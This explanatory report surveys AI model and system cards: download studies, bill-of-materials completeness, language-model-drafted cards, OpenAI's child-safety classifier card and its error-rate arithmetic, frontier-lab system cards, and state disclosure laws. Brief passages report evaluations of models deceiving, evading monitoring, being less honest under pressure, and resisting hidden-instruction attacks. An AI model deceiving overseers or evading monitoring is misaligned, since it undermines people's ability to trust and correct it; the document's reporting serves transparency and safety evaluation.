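The experiment in *What's documented in AI?* found a 29% rise in downloads, but the result was less consistent than that headline figure suggests. The researchers chose 42 models from the 5,000 most downloaded, all dating from 2021 or 2022 and with either no card or one of 100 words or fewer. A co-author employed by Hugging Face wrote the new cards, which averaged 597 words and took about 40 minutes each.

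The team uploaded 26 cards in the week of November 7, 2022, and the other 16 a week later. It compared average weekly downloads in the three weeks before and after the uploads, both for these models and for 92 similar models that received no new cards. Subtracting the change in downloads for the second group from the change for the first removes any rise or fall that affected both.

For the 26 models in the earlier batch, downloads rose by 2.2% (95% confidence interval −1.5% to 5.9%), against 2.4% for the comparison models, so the new cards made no detectable difference. The 29% rise comes entirely from the later batch of 16. Weighting the batches by size gives an average rise of about 12% across all 42 models.

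The researchers suggest that Thanksgiving may have hidden an effect in the earlier batch because fewer people were working. This is not very convincing, because Thanksgiving fell on November 24 that year, within the three weeks after both uploads, and a holiday should also have reduced downloads of the comparison models. With so few models, chance explains the difference between batches at least as well. The researchers recommend larger randomised studies.

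Even a clearer result would not show how the cards had affected users. A download doesn't show that anyone read the card, and *Learning From the Best* warns that the counts include automatic requests from scripts and applications. A card might also attract downloads simply because it makes a model look well maintained. To find out whether cards improve decisions, researchers would have to give people a task and several models, then check whether people given cards chose a suitable model more often.

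### Popular models and longer cards in 2026

Chae and colleagues found a card for 498 of the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face on January 11, 2026. Popular models were already much better documented than others in 2022, so this doesn't mean that the site as a whole has improved to the same extent.

*Learning From the Best* compares popular models with less popular ones, using data from February 28, 2026. The median card had 451 words among the top 10% of models by downloads and 234 among the bottom 80%. A randomly chosen card from the top group would be longer than one from the bottom group about 65% of the time. The researchers also trained a program to predict popularity from 26 repository features, and card length contributed more to its predictions than any other feature.

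The researchers removed models with fewer than two likes, which cut the sample from 967,002 to 66,909. Even the "unpopular" group therefore leaves out most of the models that hardly anyone has noticed, whose documentation may well be worse.

The study is observational and states clearly that it doesn't show that longer cards make models popular. A large company has both an audience and staff who can write documentation. Popularity could also come first, if users' questions prompt a developer to expand the card.

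Longer cards don't necessarily contain more about safety. Chae and colleagues found essentially no relationship, across 500 models, between a model's downloads and the number of safety-related words in its card. The developer was a better predictor of that number. Cards from Meta and Google contained many such words, while cards for Alibaba's Qwen models contained few, even though Qwen models made up 19.2% of the sample.

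### Complete files with little in them

A software bill of materials lists the components of a program so that a company can check whether it is using one with a known fault. An AI bill of materials extends the list to a model's datasets, licence, limitations and links to related work. It contains some of the same information as a model card, but in a form that software can read and compare.

Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face Models*, measured how much of this information is available. They took all 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads from a snapshot of the site and used a free generator from OWASP, a software security organisation, to create an AI bill of materials for each. The generator reads the repository, including the card, fills in a standard form and scores the result out of 100.

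Each category's score is the fraction of its fields that are present, multiplied by the category's weight. The points below are calculated from the average percentages that Erfan and colleagues report.

| Category | Maximum points | Average share present | Average points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required fields | 20 | 100% | 20.0 |
| Metadata | 20 | 40.0% | 8.0 |
| Model identity and licence | 20 | 81.8% | 16.4 |
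| Model card content | 30 | 19.5% | 5.9 |
| External links | 10 | 68.0% | 6.8 |

The points add up to about 57, and penalties for missing information bring the average down to 54.3. No model scored above 68.7.

Every file had all the required fields but less than a fifth of the model card content. The required fields are the format's name and version, a serial number and the document's version, which describe the file rather than the model. The generator fills these in itself, so a model with an empty README gets the same 20 points as one with a thorough card.

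The fields that depend on the developer were filled in much less often. Of the 97,940 files, 73.1% named a licence, 39.4% named a dataset, 16.7% listed technical limitations and 9.8% included a safety risk assessment. Only 19 gave energy consumption. Almost all had text in the description field and would have passed a check for blank descriptions, but in all except 211 the text was a placeholder.

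Some of the gaps probably come from the generator rather than the cards. It found no intended use in any of the 97,940 files, yet *Learning From the Best* describes a card with a section on intended use, the one for the popular image model Stable Diffusion v1-4. A count of zero across so many models suggests that the generator couldn't recognise the information or didn't look for it. Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that its extraction methods may have affected the results. The low figures are therefore good evidence that software cannot easily get this information from Hugging Face, but weaker evidence that developers never wrote it.

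Developers who document one aspect of a model also tend to document others. Among models that named a dataset and linked to a research paper, 49.0% of the files described technical limitations, compared with 7.2% for models with neither. A developer who has already written a paper can copy its limitations into the card.

### How language models draft cards

The same material can feed an automatic drafting system. Toma and colleagues built one called MCGenie and tested it on their 48 models as follows:

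1. They removed the existing card from each repository and collected the remaining readable files, leaving out the model's weights (the numbers it learns in training). They added the research paper if there was one, and shortened or removed some files that were too long.
2. They gave the files to Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google language model, with a template made up of the nine original sections and two new ones on how to use the model and what hardware it needs.
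3. They instructed it to use only those files, cite a source for every statement and write "Insufficient information" wherever the files had no answer.
4. Two language models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, then checked each part of the draft against the files it cited. If they disagreed, GPT-5 decided.

The checkers found no errors in 26 of the 48 drafts. Each of the other 22 had one to three faulty subsections out of 34. About 60% of the errors were mismatches with the cited source, such as a wrong dataset size. Another 23% were unsupported guesses, such as a Korean language model's specialism inferred from its name. The rest involved citations that the checkers couldn't find or confirm.

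Some mismatches came from conflicts already in the repository. For the speech recognition model Whisper large-v3, the draft listed 80 audio channels, as in the paper, but the model's configuration file lists 128. A drafting system can't reliably settle such a conflict without knowing which document is out of date, but it could flag it for the developer.

The figure of 26 correct drafts is a rough estimate, because Gemini checked its own work and the researchers did not verify the checkers' verdicts by hand. The checkers also saw only the files that a draft cited, so they could catch false statements more easily than omissions, and a draft that left out a serious weakness could pass.

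*MetaGAI* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) divides the work of writing a model card among several models. A "retriever" splits the paper and repository documents into short passages and matches each passage to the fields of the card it could help fill. Three small language models, called "generators", each write a draft from these passages. A larger "editor" compares the drafts with the original documents, removes claims about other models and merges what is left. In a sample of 100 cards, one human reviewer rated the unedited drafts at 3.7 out of 5 and the edited versions at about 4.4. A stricter reviewer gave them 3.0 and about 3.7.

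Zhang and colleagues tested ten language models by having them write model cards from research papers alone, with the edited cards as reference answers. Gemma-3-27B filled in 73% of the fields that the reference cards had filled, and AI judges rated its cards' quality at 3.9 out of 5. GPT-5-Mini filled in only 22% but scored 4.3, so a count of completed fields would have ranked the two models in the wrong order. Drafts were weakest on subjects that the papers said little about, such as ethical considerations. Zhang and colleagues recommend that people review every draft before anyone relies on it.

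Both studies used language models from 2025. Newer models probably copy figures more accurately, but they still can't provide the results of a test that nobody ran. When Toma and colleagues withheld the research papers for the 26 repositories that had one, the drafts contained no intersectional results.

### What a finished card reveals about its author

Writing a model card used to take effort. The employee who wrote cards for the download experiment needed 40 minutes for each, even with a background in AI research. A full card was therefore reasonable evidence that someone had thought about what the model was for and where it might fail. It is now much weaker evidence, because a developer can get the same headings and fluent paragraphs from a language model without reading the result.

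Automatically generated text can be especially misleading in the sections where a reader would look for that evidence. Toma and colleagues also built MCTidy, a system that rearranges an existing card under the standard headings and is instructed to add nothing. It still added or misinterpreted information in 147 of 1,440 subsections. These errors were most common in the subsections on intended users and ethical considerations, each of which had problems in 15 of the 48 cards. In the card for DeepSeek-V2-Chat, MCTidy inserted broad claims about the developer's safety practices that the original didn't contain.

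Automatically written sections of model cards can also be informative. In 2022, tools that trained a model and wrote part of its card produced about 85% of the environmental impact sections on Hugging Face. Software can record carbon emissions during training more reliably than a developer can estimate them afterwards. Readers could learn something useful about the model from these sections, but little about whether its developer cared about emissions.

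Specific details are now a better sign of care than length or completeness. Software can draft a paragraph on possible bias for almost any model, but a table of error rates by age group, with sample sizes and a link to the test data, is harder to fake because another person can repeat the test.

### What developers who adapt a model need to know

Chae and colleagues argue that even an honest, complete card in the usual format leaves out much of what other developers need. They write about open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and change. A company might train an open chat model further on its own customer conversations and release the result. The original developer has no practical way to monitor what happens next.

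The company would want to know where the model's behaviour came from. Developers often train one model on text written by another, or use a second model to score its answers. The new model may then inherit the other's biases or patterns of refusing requests, but cards rarely describe these influences in a standard way. The company would also want to know how the model responds to misuse, but a typical card warns that the model "may generate harmful content" without stating what was tested or how the safeguards failed.

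Chae and colleagues therefore propose a separate safety card. It would list the models that influenced the documented model, the methods used to make it safer, and how it behaved under specific kinds of pressure. A developer might write that the model refuses 95% of direct requests for harmful instructions, then give separate results for requests disguised as fiction or spread over several messages. The card would apply to only one release. Anyone who trained the model further would have to test it again, because further training can weaken safeguards.

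The case for these entries is sound, but the paper's statistics on current cards are less reliable. The paper reports that 75.2% of the 500 cards contain safety-specific material and that 256 mention chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks. These figures rest on a keyword search, and the keywords for that category include any form of the word "capability", so a card that praises a model's "reasoning capabilities" would count. The true share with useful safety information is probably well below 75%.

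A card also can't prevent misuse of a model. Chae and colleagues want developers to pair it with an acceptable use policy, which lists forbidden uses, and a licence that makes the policy binding. Only 21.2% of the models had such a policy in their documentation. Many used standard open-source licences such as Apache 2.0, which grant broad rights to use and modify the work and leave little room for restrictions.

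The paper considers several objections, including that compulsory disclosures, such as privacy notices, often fail to inform people while burdening everyone who must write them. It replies that model cards' readers are developers with technical knowledge, who can use more detail than an ordinary consumer. This is a reasonable answer about readers, but it does less to address the burden on writers, since the proposed card has dozens of entries and most developers in 2022 didn't write even a short section on limitations.

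Another objection is that developers will describe their own models too favourably. Chae and colleagues argue that selective disclosure is harder when the card, the policy and the licence all have to agree. But the same developer chooses all three, so comparing them would not reveal a bad test result that the developer left out. Their suggestion of outside audits and checks by the hosting site is stronger because auditors and hosts have less reason to hide such a result.

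### Studies of how people read cards

Chae and colleagues did not test their safety card with the developers it is meant for. Besides the experiment with short impact assessment cards, the most relevant study of other formats is *Interactive Model Cards*, by Crisan and colleagues. An interactive card lets readers explore a model's behaviour as well as read about it. Mitchell and colleagues had suggested a simple version, in which readers move a slider to change the decision threshold and see how the error rates change. The bank's credit-risk officer could use such a card to see how many more young applicants a stricter cut-off would reject.

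Crisan and colleagues first interviewed 10 experts in machine learning and AI, who thought aloud as they discussed the design. They then built a working prototype and compared it with standard cards in sessions with 20 non-expert analysts. Zhang and colleagues cite the study as evidence that interactive cards help people understand how a model behaves. The study had only 30 participants and mostly qualitative findings, so it is a better guide to what confuses readers than to how much an interactive card would improve their choice of model.

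## OpenAI's model card for a child-safety image classifier

OpenAI (2026) published its *CSAM Image Classifier Model Card* on November 16. The classifier estimates how likely an image is to contain child sexual abuse material (CSAM), and OpenAI offers it free to organisations it has approved. The card's audience is the safety staff at these organisations, who must decide which images to send to a human reviewer. This is a much clearer audience than that of a model card on Hugging Face, whose writer rarely knows who will read it.

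Platforms commonly use hash matching, which compares uploads with digital fingerprints of already verified abuse images. It can't detect new images, whether photographed or AI-generated, because no fingerprints of them exist yet. A classifier can detect new images, but it also misses some and flags innocent ones. A platform needs to know how often each mistake happens before it relies on a classifier.

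### What platforms could learn about earlier classifiers

Seven months before OpenAI's release, *Why AI ‘Model Cards’ Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety* (François, Mitchell and colleagues, 2026) described a market in which buyers could learn very little. There were fewer than five commercial classifiers for new abuse images. Most platforms that disclosed which one they used named either Safer, from the child-safety nonprofit Thorn, or Google's Content Safety API.

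Developers build child-safety image classifiers in two ways. Some train a model on confirmed abuse images. Others combine a nudity detector with a model that estimates age, which avoids handling illegal material but can miss an image in which the child's face is hidden. According to François and colleagues, a safety engineer typically couldn't find out which method a vendor used, how often the product missed AI-generated images, or whether it worked equally well on all skin tones. In their experience, organisations routinely give up on these tools because they can't evaluate them.

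An engineer could usually learn what the output looked like. *CSAM Detection*, the documentation for a classifier that the moderation company Hive offers with Thorn, explains that each result includes a confidence score between 0 and 1. The engineer must still choose a cut-off for sending content to a reviewer. In *Understanding category_scores moderation values*, a discussion on OpenAI's developer forum, a user of the company's general moderation model asked how to choose a cut-off. Another user replied that OpenAI should publish the one it uses itself, since developers could only guess.

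### Why most flags can be wrong

Four terms describe how a classifier performs on a platform:

- The *decision threshold* is the score at which the platform flags an image.
- *Recall* is the share of abusive images that the classifier flags.
- The *false positive rate* is the share of innocent images that it flags.
- *Precision* is the share of flagged images that are actually abusive.

Precision depends on how common abusive images are, unlike recall, which is measured only on abusive images, and the false positive rate, which is measured only on the rest. In an invented example, users upload 10 million images to a platform in a day, 100 of them are abusive, and the classifier has 90% recall and a 0.1% false positive rate.

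The classifier finds 90 of the 100 abusive images. It also flags 0.1% of the 9,999,900 innocent ones, or about 10,000. The platform's reviewers therefore receive about 10,090 images. Precision is 90 ÷ 10,090, or about 0.9%, so more than 99% of the flags are wrong despite the low false positive rate.

If a reviewer needs 30 seconds for each image, the day's flags take 84 hours to check. Viewing this material can harm reviewers' mental health, so the platform might limit each person to five hours a day. It would then need 17 reviewers every day to find 90 images.

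The platform can reduce the work by raising the threshold, but it will then miss more abuse. The table shows three possible settings for the same invented classifier.

| Threshold | Recall | False positive rate | Images flagged | Abusive images missed | Precision | Review time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 95% | 0.5% | 50,095 | 5 | 0.2% | 417 hours |
| 0.80 | 90% | 0.1% | 10,090 | 10 | 0.9% | 84 hours |
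| 0.95 | 70% | 0.01% | 1,070 | 30 | 6.5% | 9 hours |

Lowering the threshold from 0.95 to 0.80 finds 20 more abusive images and takes 75 more hours of work, or just under four hours per extra image. Lowering it again to 0.50 finds only five more and takes another 333 hours, or about 67 hours per extra image. With these figures, which a score alone doesn't provide, a platform might reasonably make the first change but not the second, perhaps because its staff could instead investigate the accounts behind images they had already found.

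### How OpenAI tested the classifier

OpenAI trained and tested the classifier with help from the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the US nonprofit that receives platforms' reports of abuse images. NCMEC gave OpenAI controlled access to data from past cases. ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) describes OpenAI's model card as the first for a classifier of child sexual abuse material (CSAM). ROOST provides free safety software, including a review tool called Coop that works with the classifier. OpenAI reports results for photographs and AI-generated images, and breaks performance down by age, race and sex.

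Testing on labelled images is the practical way to measure recall, because the tester knows how many abusive images the classifier should have found, but it is a poor way to predict precision. If the invented classifier were tested on 1,000 abusive and 1,000 innocent images, it would flag 900 abusive images and one innocent one. Its precision would be 99.9%, compared with 0.9% on the platform. OpenAI explains in the card why the two figures can differ so much, which should stop a buyer from assuming that the classifier will be as precise in use as it was in testing.

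OpenAI also compared the classifier with its existing tool on user-uploaded images. By its estimate, the new classifier would catch about as many abusive images with 48% fewer flags, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026). The existing tool may have been Thorn's, which OpenAI was using in September 2025, according to its *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025).

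OpenAI also claims that the new flags are about twice as likely to be right. This restates the same finding, because catching the same number of abusive images with 52% as many flags multiplies precision by about 1.9. On the invented platform, this would cut daily review from 84 hours to 44, but precision would still be only 1.7%. Platforms can't tell from a relative improvement how much review work would remain, only how much they would save.

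Three companies tried the classifier before its release, and Newsroom America gives a result from each:

| Company | Result | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| fal, which hosts image and video generators | Reviewers confirmed 72% of high-confidence flags as new abuse material | Precision at a high threshold |
| invideo AI, which makes video software | One in four flagged cases led to a ban | How often a flag led to action under the company's rules |
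| SafetyKit, which sells moderation software | The classifier detected 90% of cases involving drawings or animations that sexualise children | Recall for one kind of image |

These results are encouraging, but they measure different things, so they don't show which company benefited most from the classifier. fal's 72% figure is far above the precision in the invented example. To reach 72% on the invented platform with 70% recall, a classifier could flag only about 27 of nearly 10 million innocent images. Either abuse makes up a much larger share of what fal checks, or the real classifier makes far fewer false flags at high confidence, or both. Another platform can't assume it would reach 72% without testing the classifier on its own images.

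### Lower recall for images tagged as Black

The most troubling result in the card is a racial gap in detection. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, point out that the main detection signal caught about 61.3% of abusive images tagged as Black, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups. If the test images resemble those that people actually share, abuse of Black children is more likely to go undetected.

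Chance probably doesn't explain the whole gap. Even if the test had included only 75 images tagged as Black, the 95% confidence interval would run from roughly 50% to 72%, still well below the other groups' results. Part of the gap could come from other differences between the images, such as the children's ages, since the classifier also does worse on the youngest children. Results for each combination of age and race would help separate the effects of age and race.

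Other classifiers may well have similar gaps. Safe Online's *Evaluating AI Tools with Ethics, Fairness, and Purpose in Mind*, which describes research from the University of Bristol, reports that existing detection tools often underperform for victims from underrepresented backgrounds. Buyers can't check whether a particular competitor's classifier does better than OpenAI's, because competitors haven't published comparable cards.

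A platform that knows about the gap could lower the threshold for all images and pay for the extra review. It could add a second classifier, though other developers haven't published figures showing whether theirs catch the images that OpenAI's misses. After one confirmed case, it could also investigate more of the images uploaded by that account to find others the classifier missed.

### The argument that the card makes children safer

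Rodriguez and colleagues argue that publishing these figures itself advances child safety. Platforms can set thresholds and plan human review around known weaknesses, while developers and research funders can see which improvements are most urgent. Companies could also agree on standard measures and track whether detection is improving.

Companies have kept quiet because a developer that publishes its misses invites criticism and perhaps legal liability, and the first to publish has no competitors' figures to put its own in context. OpenAI has now taken those risks, which makes it easier for others to follow. The article credits OpenAI with revealing the racial gap but says it should also investigate the causes and demonstrate improvement.

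This argument is persuasive about what platforms can now do, but doesn't show that they have done it. The article appeared eight days after the card, too early to know whether any platform had changed its threshold. The article cites evidence that transparency reduced racial bias elsewhere in image recognition, but developers may face less pressure here because dissatisfied customers have so few other classifiers to choose from.

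Some of the card's supporters also have a stake in it. Margaret Mitchell, who co-wrote the article, led the original model card proposal. Her co-author Camille François is the founding president of ROOST, which OpenAI backs, according to The Star's *Google and OpenAI back new safety tools to combat child sexual abuse* (2025). Their praise is therefore weaker evidence than praise from unconnected people would be, although they also pointed out the result that reflects worst on OpenAI.

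OpenAI hasn't tested the classifier on video. The card's racial labels follow US categories, which don't measure physical appearance, as Rodriguez and colleagues note, so they are a crude way to find out whether skin tone causes the misses. Results on NCMEC's data may also differ from results on other collections, such as the UK's Child Abuse Image Database.

OpenAI warns developers who use its general moderation model that they may need to recalibrate their policies when it upgrades the model, because the scores can change. If an upgrade also changes the child-safety classifier's scores, a threshold chosen using the November card could start to produce more flags or more misses.

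### Checking results when the test images are illegal

Outsiders can check most models by collecting test data and repeating the developer's evaluation, but for this classifier, possessing the data would usually be a crime. Developers are restricted too. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that US law prohibits it from using even simulated abuse material to test its AI models for weaknesses.

A platform can check precision for itself, because its reviewers see the flagged images and can count how many are abusive. Recall is much harder to check, since nobody looks at the millions of images that the classifier does not flag. A platform could test recall by submitting images it has already confirmed as abusive and counting the misses, but OpenAI tells developers never to submit known abuse material. Platforms therefore depend on the card more for recall than for precision.

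François and colleagues propose closed evaluation servers. A trusted body such as NCMEC or the Internet Watch Foundation, a British hotline for reporting abuse images, would keep a set of verified images on a secure system. Developers would submit their models without seeing the images, and the body would return results broken down by image type, demographic group and origin. Buyers could then compare products on the same test.

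This is the most promising idea so far, but the operator would have to design the test carefully. NCMEC's data helped to train OpenAI's classifier, so a test that reused those images would overstate the classifier's accuracy. The operator would also need to add new images regularly and limit how often a developer could submit a model, to keep developers from gradually tuning their products to the test. In the card, OpenAI calls for shared, independent benchmarks, and ROOST has begun research on the accuracy of detection tools.

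Outsiders can also examine how a tool works without building a public test set. *Towards a framework for evaluating CSAM prevention and detection* describes how REPHRAIN, a UK research centre, assessed five government-funded prototypes for detecting abuse in encrypted messaging services. It calls this the first independent public evaluation of automated industry tools for protecting children online. Such a review can identify privacy risks and weak evidence, but a platform would still need error rates to set a threshold.

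Some people worry that publishing a classifier's weaknesses helps offenders avoid detection. François and colleagues reply that offenders find weaknesses anyway, and that platforms should use several safeguards so that detection doesn't depend on any one of them. This reply is convincing for overall error rates, which platforms need and which give offenders little practical help, but it would be less convincing for a detailed account of which changes to an image defeat the classifier.

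### From a figure to a staffing decision

OpenAI's information sheet for its general moderation model, *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (June 2026), gives a score of 0.872 for detecting text that sexualises minors. The score is the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises performance across all thresholds and has a maximum of 1. It helps a researcher compare two models on the same test. But even an accurate score can be hard for a platform to use, because the platform must choose one threshold and can't calculate from 0.872 how many reviewers that choice would require.

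The child-safety card is easier to use because OpenAI knows who will act on it and what they must decide. ROOST explains that OpenAI approves only organisations that can review flagged images and report them to NCMEC. Each approved organisation must therefore choose a threshold and find enough reviewers for the images flagged at that threshold. Recall and precision are directly relevant to choosing the threshold. Readers can also calculate the false positive rate from recall, precision and the proportion of abusive images in the test set.

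The false positive rate is especially useful because a platform rarely knows how much abuse it hosts. On the invented platform, at the middle threshold, the classifier would flag about 10,010 images a day if 10 were abusive and about 10,900 if 1,000 were. Precision would rise from 0.09% to 8.3%, but the workload would grow by only 9%. So a platform can estimate how many reviewers to hire from its daily uploads and the false positive rate, then adjust the number after a trial on its own images.

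## System cards from the leading AI labs

Unlike OpenAI's child-safety classifier, a general-purpose model such as GPT-6 has many uses. People write software with it, ask it about their symptoms and let it operate their computers. The leading labs document such models in system cards.

Unlike a model card, a system card also covers what surrounds the model in use, such as filters that block some requests, instructions the lab adds to conversations, tools the model can operate, and rules about who gets access. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which have identical weights but different safeguards, so a description of the weights alone would not distinguish them. Anyone can use Fable, which has extra safeguards that block risky tasks in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos relaxes some of these safeguards for people and organisations that Anthropic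 has vetted.

OpenAI published an early system card with GPT-4 in March 2023, and labs now use the format to explain why they judged a model safe enough to release. Anthropic publishes a system card with each model and, on a separate schedule, a risk report that covers all its models. It explains in each card whether the new model changes the conclusions of the latest risk report.

### Inside Anthropic's September 2026 card

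Anthropic published the system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 on September 1, 2026. It opens with a four-page summary and has eight main sections before the appendix. The page counts below are calculated from its contents list.

| Section | Pages | What Anthropic reports | One finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Introduction | 3 | Training data, usage rules, who ran the tests | The model's knowledge ends in June 2026 |
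| Catastrophic risk | 31 | Help with weapons, automation of AI research, risk from the model's own conduct | Anthropic raised its estimate of risk from the model's own conduct from "very low" to "low" |
| Cybersecurity | 14 | Skill at finding and exploiting software flaws, and the safeguards against misuse | The model matches or exceeds Mythos 5 on Anthropic's own tests |
| Safeguards and harmlessness | 18 | Responses to harmful and harmless requests, child safety, mental health, bias | It handles single harmful requests badly somewhat more often than recent Claude models |
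| Agentic safety | 13 | Misuse of a model that can act, and resistance to instructions hidden in web pages or files | It is Anthropic's most robust model so far on one outside test of hidden instructions |
| Alignment | 49 | Deception, breaking of restrictions, ability to evade monitoring | It is less honest under pressure than recent Claude models |
| Model welfare | 27 | How the model describes its own situation and preferences | It views its circumstances mildly positively |
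| Capabilities | 40 | Scores in coding, science, office work and other fields | It matches or beats Fable 5 at about half the cost per task on coding tests |

Anthropic has since upgraded both products (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Mowshowitz (2026) reviews the newer card in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* and finds the main sections in the same order. The September card is more useful for a comparison because OpenAI published its own card two days later.

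The biology tests show how Anthropic uses scores to reach a decision. Anthropic defines two levels of danger. A model at the lower level, CB-1, could significantly help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons. A model at the higher level, CB-2, could replace the experts whose scarcity currently limits the development of new ones.

For CB-1, Anthropic relies heavily on automated tests and sets a threshold for a notable score on each. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks, where any score above 0.80 is notable. On the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about laboratory problems, it scored 0.58, compared with the experts' average of 0.221. It did much worse on a test of evading the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders, meeting all the criteria for one pathogen out of ten. Even the "low concern" level requires all ten.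 Anthropic concludes that the model may have reached CB-1 and applies the safeguards it uses for models at that level.

Human judgement matters more for CB-2. Specialists worked through weapons scenarios with the model and rated its help from 0 to 4, where 4 means insights comparable to a world-leading expert's. The biologists' median rating was 2. Two chemistry experts found the model comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, but a third gave it 0. In a separate exercise, five teams had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from an engineered disease. Teams with plant-disease specialists did slightly better than teams of general biologists, but the graders couldn't reliably tell their work apart. Seven of the nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model.

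Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.1 falls short of CB-2, citing its lack of original ideas, poor strategic judgement and mistakes that only experts would catch. The specialists' ratings support this decision. The crop exercise is evidence against it, because generalists with the model almost matched specialists, but five teams are too few to be conclusive and the plant specialists weren't necessarily world leaders. Anthropic acknowledges some uncertainty and restricts the model's help with advanced biology. The card includes the evidence on both sides, so readers can follow the reasoning and disagree with it.

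### OpenAI's card from the same week

OpenAI published its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on September 3 and added appendices later that month. With the appendices, the card is about 250,000 characters long as plain text, while Anthropic's card is about 390,000. Cards of this size are now normal. In *Model cards...collect ‘em all?*, Campsie, Hall and wisdom (2026) gathered 22 model and system cards and found that the system cards averaged about 30,700 words, with Anthropic's the longest on average.

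| | Anthropic, Mythos 5.1 | OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Main dangerous ability | May help people make known biological or chemical weapons | Can find and exploit unknown software flaws without a person guiding each step |
| Virology test | 58%, against an expert average of 22.1% | 55.8%, against a threshold of 31%, roughly the 80th percentile of experts |
| Topics with their own section | Model welfare, general capabilities | Health, factual errors, OpenAI's internal use of the model |
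| Outside organisations involved in testing | METR, SecureBio, Dyno Therapeutics, Frontier Design Group and others | UK AI Security Institute (AISI), Apollo Research, SecureBio, Irregular, Gray Swan and others |

The two labs use several of the same tests. Besides the virology questions, both report results on ExploitBench and ExploitGym, which measure whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Both also use a Dyno Therapeutics task in which the model predicts which variants of a virus shell will assemble properly.

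OpenAI explains the virology test more fully. The test has 322 questions, each followed by four to ten statements, and a model gets credit only if it picks out every true statement and no false ones. The human scores come from 36 virologists. Anthropic refers readers to its earlier cards for such details, so a newcomer will find the score easier to understand in OpenAI's card. Anthropic gives more information about human judgement in biology. It plots each expert's rating and prints the scale they used, so readers can see that one chemist found the model useless.

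In the best parts of both cards, the labs explain why a good result may be misleading. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, but OpenAI warns that some of the flaws may have been in its training data. In one task, the model failed to exploit the assigned flaw and instead used a different one it had memorized. OpenAI therefore built a second version of the benchmark from flaws disclosed after the model's training data ended. Astra still did much better on this version than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, which is stronger evidence of skill than the perfect score.

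Both labs also correct their cards after release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, published on June 9, has a change log that lists corrections made two days later, including to charts that named the wrong product. OpenAI's log for Astra shows that the company revised the health results on September 22 because it had set up the original tests incorrectly. A hospital that consulted the card on September 10 would have seen the wrong figures, but it could later learn of the error from the log.

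### Google's late card for Gemini 2.5 Pro

Labs have not always published a card on time. On March 25, 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, without one. Google had promised the White House in 2023 that it would publish reports on all significant new models, and it made further transparency commitments at an AI summit in Seoul in 2024. Although the public could already use the model, Google called the release "experimental" and said it would publish a card once the model was generally available.

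Google published a six-page card 22 days after the release, on April 16. TechCrunch reported that experts found it too sparse to show whether the company was keeping its promises. Google published a fuller version in late April. That August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking its Seoul commitments, but Google said it was honouring them.

The delay made the card less useful, whether or not it broke Google's promises. Companies that started building products on Gemini 2.5 Pro in its first three weeks had to rely on Google's announcement and their own tests. The card could still help later customers.

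Google's documentation has improved since. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) reports that the documentation for Gemini 3 has detailed sections on training data, architecture and safety tests. More companies now publish such documents as well. Free Systems' *Model Cards*, a site that condenses them into a trading-card format, covers 28 models from nine labs, including two later Gemini models.

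The amount of information still varies. Campsie and colleagues describe Grok 4.6, which xAI released in August 2026, as the first Grok model with extensive documentation. xAI had already published some material on Grok 4.1, which Mamirov and colleagues reviewed.

### What California and New York require

In California, a missing card can now break the law. SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on January 1, 2026. It applies to developers of "frontier" models, which it defines as models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. A developer must publish a report no later than the day it releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified version. The report must give:

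- the release date, the languages the model supports and the kinds of output it produces
- the intended uses and any general restrictions on use
- the developer's website and a way to contact the developer

Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part. The law defines catastrophic risk in terms of incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. These developers must also publish a safety framework, review it every year and explain any material change within 30 days.

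A developer can include the required report in a system card. Anthropic's introduction covers several items on California's list in short statements, for example that Claude produces only text and that readers can contact the company through its support page. These statements take almost no effort to write, while the risk summaries take more, but the law lets the developer choose the tests and the level of detail. A company could probably comply with a few pages, far fewer than either September card contains.

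The law prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. Developers may remove trade secrets and security-sensitive details from what they publish, but they must describe and justify the omissions.

SB 53 might not have settled the dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro. It exempts access that a developer gives others mainly to develop or evaluate a model, so a company could argue that an experimental release needs no report. That argument would be weak for a model that anyone can use for ordinary work.

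As amended, New York's RAISE Act closely follows the Californian law. From January 1, 2027, it will require developers with revenue above $500 million to publish a safety framework. It will also require a report at each release. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Both states also require developers to report serious incidents. A lab can probably use one system card for both states, so for published documents New York mainly adds another authority that can enforce the rules.

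### How the AI Transparency Atlas scores documentation

Outside researchers grade the documents, but neither state does. Mamirov and colleagues built a program that scores a model's public documentation for completeness. They based its categories on the EU AI Act's documentation requirements, a Stanford University transparency index, and the sections of published cards.

| Category | Weight | Items | Examples |
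|---|---|---|---|
| Safety evaluation | 25% | 9 | Resistance to jailbreaks, false statements, deception |
| Critical risk | 20% | 5 | Weapons, cyberattacks, child safety |
| Model details | 15% | 9 | Version, architecture, release date |
| Model data | 15% | 3 | Training data and how the developer processed it |
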